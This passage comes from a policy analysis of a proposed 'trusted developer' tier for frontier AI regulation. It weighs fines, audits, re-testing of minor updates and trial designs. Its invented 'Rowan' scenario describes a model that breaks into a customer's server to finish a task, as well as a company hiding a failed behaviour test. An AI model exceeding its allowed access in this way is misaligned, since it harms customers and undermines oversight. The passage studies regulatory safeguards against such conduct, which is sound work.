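Their main comparison is with financial services, where a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. But American banks are closely supervised. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) report in *An FDA for AI?* that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter.

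Duplicated reviews waste companies' effort, which is another reason to want a tier, but governments can fix this without judging any developer's record. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork of state laws, and Khan points out that the state laws, the EU's code and existing federal arrangements don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York and California will both accept incident reporting under equivalent federal rules in place of their own. Any covered developer can use this option, regardless of its record.

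### Why approving each model is also difficult

A supporter of the tier might reply that the alternative, approving models one at a time, would work even worse. Carpenter and Ezell give some support to this view. Under approval regulation, a company must test a product before going further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. This suits drugs because the regulator can identify the molecule, follow the trials as they happen and look for known dangers such as liver damage. Frontier AI differs in several ways:

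- Developers and their customers can modify a model after approval, and nobody has settled how large a change makes it a new product.
- Experts can't put reliable probabilities on some of the harms and may not have imagined others. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests similarly left out a severe enough fall in house prices.
- The regulator may see only part of the evidence. It might know about a laboratory but not all its tests, or examine a model but not a later modified version.
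- Some developers may work in secret or move to countries with weaker rules.

Even drug regulators struggle to make companies finish the studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

They leave open the possibility of approval for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 without any power to block a new drug, and Congress required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. They suggest that regulators might likewise learn from lighter AI rules before adopting stricter ones, but acknowledge that this gradual approach is a poor fit for the most severe risks, because society may struggle to recover from the first mistake.

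Most of these difficulties would also affect a trusted-developer tier. A regulator that can't measure how dangerous a model is can't measure how well a company has controlled that danger in the past. A tier also gives the regulator fewer chances to discover something it didn't anticipate.

### Objections to a tier

The small number of frontier AI companies is a problem for any system that compares them with one another. OSHA can compare a factory's injury rate with an industry average, but Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so one bad performer could shift the average a good deal. A regulator could instead give every company's models the same tests, as AISI has done, and compare each company with its own past results.

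That would help with measurement, but the regulator would still gain little. Earned autonomy saves the most work when there are thousands of good firms that don't need inspecting. Khan argues that with about five frontier developers, the government could assess them all itself, and that this might be quicker to set up than a system of private assessors. She accepts that the work could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, so the regulator would probably save work mainly on updates.

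A more serious objection is that some harms can't be reversed. Restoring full oversight of an AI company would be little use after its model had helped someone start a pandemic. Supporters can answer that the tier need not affect any test for catastrophic risks. This is a good answer, but a tier with that limit would lack most of what a company would want from trusted status.

A similar compromise applies to new capabilities. A company's record covers models it has already built, so the regulator should limit its trust to changes that add no important capabilities, much as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. Someone still has to decide which changes qualify, and the company will know first. A record is more useful here because companies make this decision many times a year, and the regulator can check the decisions and count the mistakes.

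The regulator would still depend heavily on what developers tell it, and a company might have a clean record because it is good at hiding problems. Random re-tests, unannounced visits and protection for whistleblowers would reduce this risk, but they would also use some of the staff time the tier was meant to save.

Finally, a tier based on past conduct favours companies that have had time to build a record. New companies start with an advantage, because New York has followed California in applying its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But they lose that advantage abruptly when they grow. In Illinois, the annual audit requirement will start in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Khan compares such requirements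 to a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier tier.

A trusted tier would burden newcomers more than established rivals. If the regulator took two weeks to check each update, a newcomer's improvements would reach customers two weeks later than a trusted competitor's. The regulator could reduce this disadvantage by granting trusted status after a set number of checked updates rather than a set number of years, and by paying for a newcomer's first tests, but established companies would still have a head start.

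Anthropic would probably be among the first to apply for trusted status, yet its framework seems to leave no room for such a status. Under the framework, a regulator would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and no developer would gain an advantage for reasons unrelated to its model's capabilities or evaluation record.

### What fines and loss of status could deter

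Trusted status would give regulators something to take away, which would be useful where fines are too small to influence large developers, as they mostly are in the United States. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI had $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). The table shows how long each company would take to earn the maximum fine at that rate.

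| Maximum fine | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million: any violation in California, or a first one in New York or Illinois | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| $3 million: a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | 23 minutes | 40 minutes |
| $30 million: a repeat violation under New York's original law | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| $365 million: a year-long violation under the July version of the FRONTIER Act | 2 days | 3 days |
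| 3 percent of annual turnover: the EU's AI Act | 11 days | 11 days |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) give the state limits on fines. The limits apply to each violation, so a company that broke several rules could pay more. Revenue overstates what a company can easily afford, and Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a loss that quarter. Still, a company with that much revenue is unlikely to change its plans over a $1 million fine alone.

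Suppose Anthropic could release a model a month early by skipping a safety test, and that doing so would raise that month's revenue by 1 percent, or about $57 million. If it had a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be at least $113 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. No single state fine is close to that large, and the FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day would take nearly four months to reach it. If the early release raised revenue by 5 percent, the fine would have to be about $567 million, more than the bill allows for a year-long violation.

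At that point, the threat of losing trusted status could fill the gap only if the status was worth a lot. Suppose it lets a company release 30 minor updates a year two weeks sooner, and each one adds a tenth of a percent to revenue. For Anthropic that would be worth about $78 million a year. Losing it would cost more than a state fine, but would not outweigh a gain of $283 million from the 5 percent case. A tier that also let companies release major models without waiting would be worth far more, and the threat of losing it would be a much stronger deterrent, but the regulator would have to give up the tests it most needs.

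A regulator can avoid this trade-off if it can delay a company's next major release. The possible remedies in Anthropic's framework include fines that rise with global revenue and a bar on deploying further covered models until the developer has corrected its violations. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this kind of power works on drug companies because their newest products earn the most, so even a rich company needs to stay on good terms with the regulator. The same is probably true of AI developers, and the regulator could use this power without a trusted tier.

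Fines tied to revenue would also help, if the regulator can rely on the revenue figures. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion. A 3 percent fine would have been $600 million higher under the earlier estimate.

A government might not punish a company it relies on. OpenAI's blueprint would ban federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. The ban is sensible, but Khan warns that it could leave the government buying from a short list of established companies. Officials with two or three approved suppliers might hesitate to declare one untrustworthy. The FAA was in a similar position because it could not realistically do without Boeing's representatives.

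There are also reasons to expect governments to be firmer with AI companies. In June 2026, the Trump administration delayed the release of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many customers can also switch AI models more easily than an airline can replace its fleet. A government will probably be more willing to revoke trusted status if the company can keep selling its existing models and only has to wait for extra tests on new ones.

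### Which duties a good record could lighten

A regulator could relax a duty for a trusted company if mistakes would happen often enough to be counted, do limited harm, and be visible to someone outside the company, but few duties meet all three conditions.

| Duty | Could a good record lighten it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the regulator to repeat tests on a minor update | Yes | The regulator can re-test a random sample and count the errors |
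| Full yearly audits of internal procedures | To some extent | A shorter audit may be enough in some years if procedures and senior staff have not changed |
| Filing the same report with several governments | The record is irrelevant | Governments can accept one another's forms from every company |
| Incident reports | No | The regulator needs them to learn that it has trusted the wrong company |
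| Unannounced access to staff, records and models | No | A company can prepare for a visit it expects |
| Tests of new capabilities | No | The company's record comes from less capable models |
| Regular reports on overall risk | No | They include internal models, which outsiders know least about |

The regulator should judge whether an update is minor by how the model behaves as well as by what it can do. Read literally, Anthropic's rule for system cards would not require a new card for a model that was more reckless than its predecessor but no more capable, as long as its safeguards were no weaker. The public might then not learn of the change until the company's next risk report, which could be six months away.

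### An example scheme

Rowan is an imaginary frontier developer, and the figures below are also invented. Under baseline oversight, Rowan sends the regulator its test results for every minor update and waits two weeks while an outside evaluator repeats the tests. The regulator assigns evaluators at random, so Rowan can't choose a lenient one.

Rowan applies for trusted status after two years and 60 minor updates. Each time, the evaluators agreed that the update was minor and that Rowan's results were accurate. Rowan also reported its incidents on time, and a confidential survey found no sign that managers had put pressure on safety staff. After 60 correct decisions in a row, the evaluators can be 95 percent confident that Rowan's error rate is no higher than about 5 percent, as long as it keeps working the same way. This is much stronger evidence than ten releases without a catastrophe, but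 it concerns the accuracy of Rowan's decisions and reports, which matters less than whether its releases could cause a catastrophe.

Rowan's next update makes its model better at spreadsheets. To count as minor, the update must not give the model new tools or weaken its safeguards, and every score on a fixed set of capability and behaviour tests must stay within margins the regulator set beforehand. Rowan runs the tests, sends in the results and releases the update the same day.

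The evaluators then re-test half of Rowan's updates, chosen at random. If Rowan began to mislabel three of its 30 updates a year, the evaluators would have an 88 percent chance of examining at least one of them. If they re-tested only a quarter, the chance would fall to 58 percent. Harrington's model suggests that trusted firms start to cheat when checks become too rare, so the regulator should be slow to reduce the sample. The re-tests happen after release, so customers might use a bad update for a couple of weeks. This is the main risk of the scheme and a good reason to define minor updates narrowly.

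Some months later, Rowan finishes a model that can work without supervision for a week. Despite Rowan's trusted status, the model faces the same tests and deadlines as an equally capable one from a newcomer. The regulator has 30 days to test it before Rowan's staff use it widely, and another 30 before the public can use it. If the regulator runs late, it can take a short extension, which Khan suggests instead of the automatic release in OpenAI's blueprint.

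Four months after the release, Rowan discovers that the model has broken into a customer's server to finish a task, and reports the break-in within 72 hours. The regulator suspends same-day updates to this model while it investigates, but doesn't revoke Rowan's status for making the report, because that would encourage companies to keep quiet. The regulator finds that a recent update made the model more reckless, and that Rowan's managers had left a failed behaviour test out of the results they submitted.

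The regulator then consults a published table.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An honest mistake, promptly reported | Evaluators check every update to that model before release for six months |
| Careless labelling or a late report | The company loses trusted status for all its models until it has 30 more clean updates |
| A hidden incident or falsified results | The company loses trusted status until it has 60 more clean updates, and can't release another major model until the regulator confirms that it has fixed the cause |

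Leaving out a failed test counts as falsifying results, so Rowan faces the most severe consequence. It can ask a court for a quick review, which is one of the safeguards in Anthropic's framework. Rowan withdraws the faulty update, and its customers, including government agencies, keep using the earlier version of the model. The regulator can therefore punish Rowan without cutting off its own government's access to the model.

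### Testing the scheme with five companies

Five companies are too few for a useful comparison between trusted and untrusted developers, but together they might release 150 minor updates a year. Once all five had qualified as trusted, the regulator could run a trial on the updates. A random draw would decide whether evaluators repeated the company's tests before or after each release, and the company would learn which only after submitting its results. The regulator would count how many updates in each group caused a reportable problem within 90 days. This design would avoid a problem with the FAA's comparison of its own checks with Boeing's, in which Boeing's staff knew who was doing the checks each week.

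After two years, each group would contain about 150 updates. If 4 percent of the updates checked before release caused problems and 12 percent of the others did, the regulator would expect six problems in one group and 18 in the other. It would have roughly a 70 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If the true rates were 4 and 6 percent, it would expect six and nine problems, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The trial could therefore detect a large loss of safety but probably not a small one.

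The regulator could learn more by giving each company a model deliberately trained to have a hidden fault and seeing whether the company finds and reports it. The regulator could do this many times without putting the public at risk, although companies might take more care if they realised they were being tested.

Neither method would show whether trusted status made a company more or less careful overall, because a change in overall care would affect all its updates. The regulator could admit qualifying companies on randomly chosen dates and look for changes after each one joined, but with five companies the results would be only suggestive. Catastrophes would be too rare to measure. Before starting, the regulator should publish the level of problems at which it would end the tier, and the law could make the tier expire unless the regulator publishes the results.
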